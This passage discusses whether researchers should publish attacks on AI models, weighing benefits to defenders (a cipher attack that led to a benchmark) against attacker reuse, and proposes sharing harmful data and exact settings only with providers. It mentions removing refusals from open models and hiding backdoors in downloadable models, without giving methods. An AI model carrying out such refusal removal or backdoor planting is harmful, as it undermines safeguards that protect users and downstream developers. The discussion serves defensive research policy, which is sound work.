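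Publishing attacks clearly helps defenders. Youstra and colleagues could build their benchmark because Halawi and colleagues had described the cipher attack, and Egler and colleagues could then reuse the benchmark's code. Without published attacks, customers would also have to trust a provider's claim that its checks work. The main objection is that working instructions save attackers as much effort as they save defenders, and attackers can use them immediately while the provider is still testing a response.

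Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing the mechanism and results but sharing harmful training data and exact settings only with providers and vetted colleagues, though fewer people can then check the work. How much to withhold depends on what the attack adds to what criminals can already do. Instructions for removing refusals from an open model add little, since anyone can download a model without them. Instructions for hiding a reliable backdoor in a model that other people will download could add much more, so the case for withholding them is stronger.
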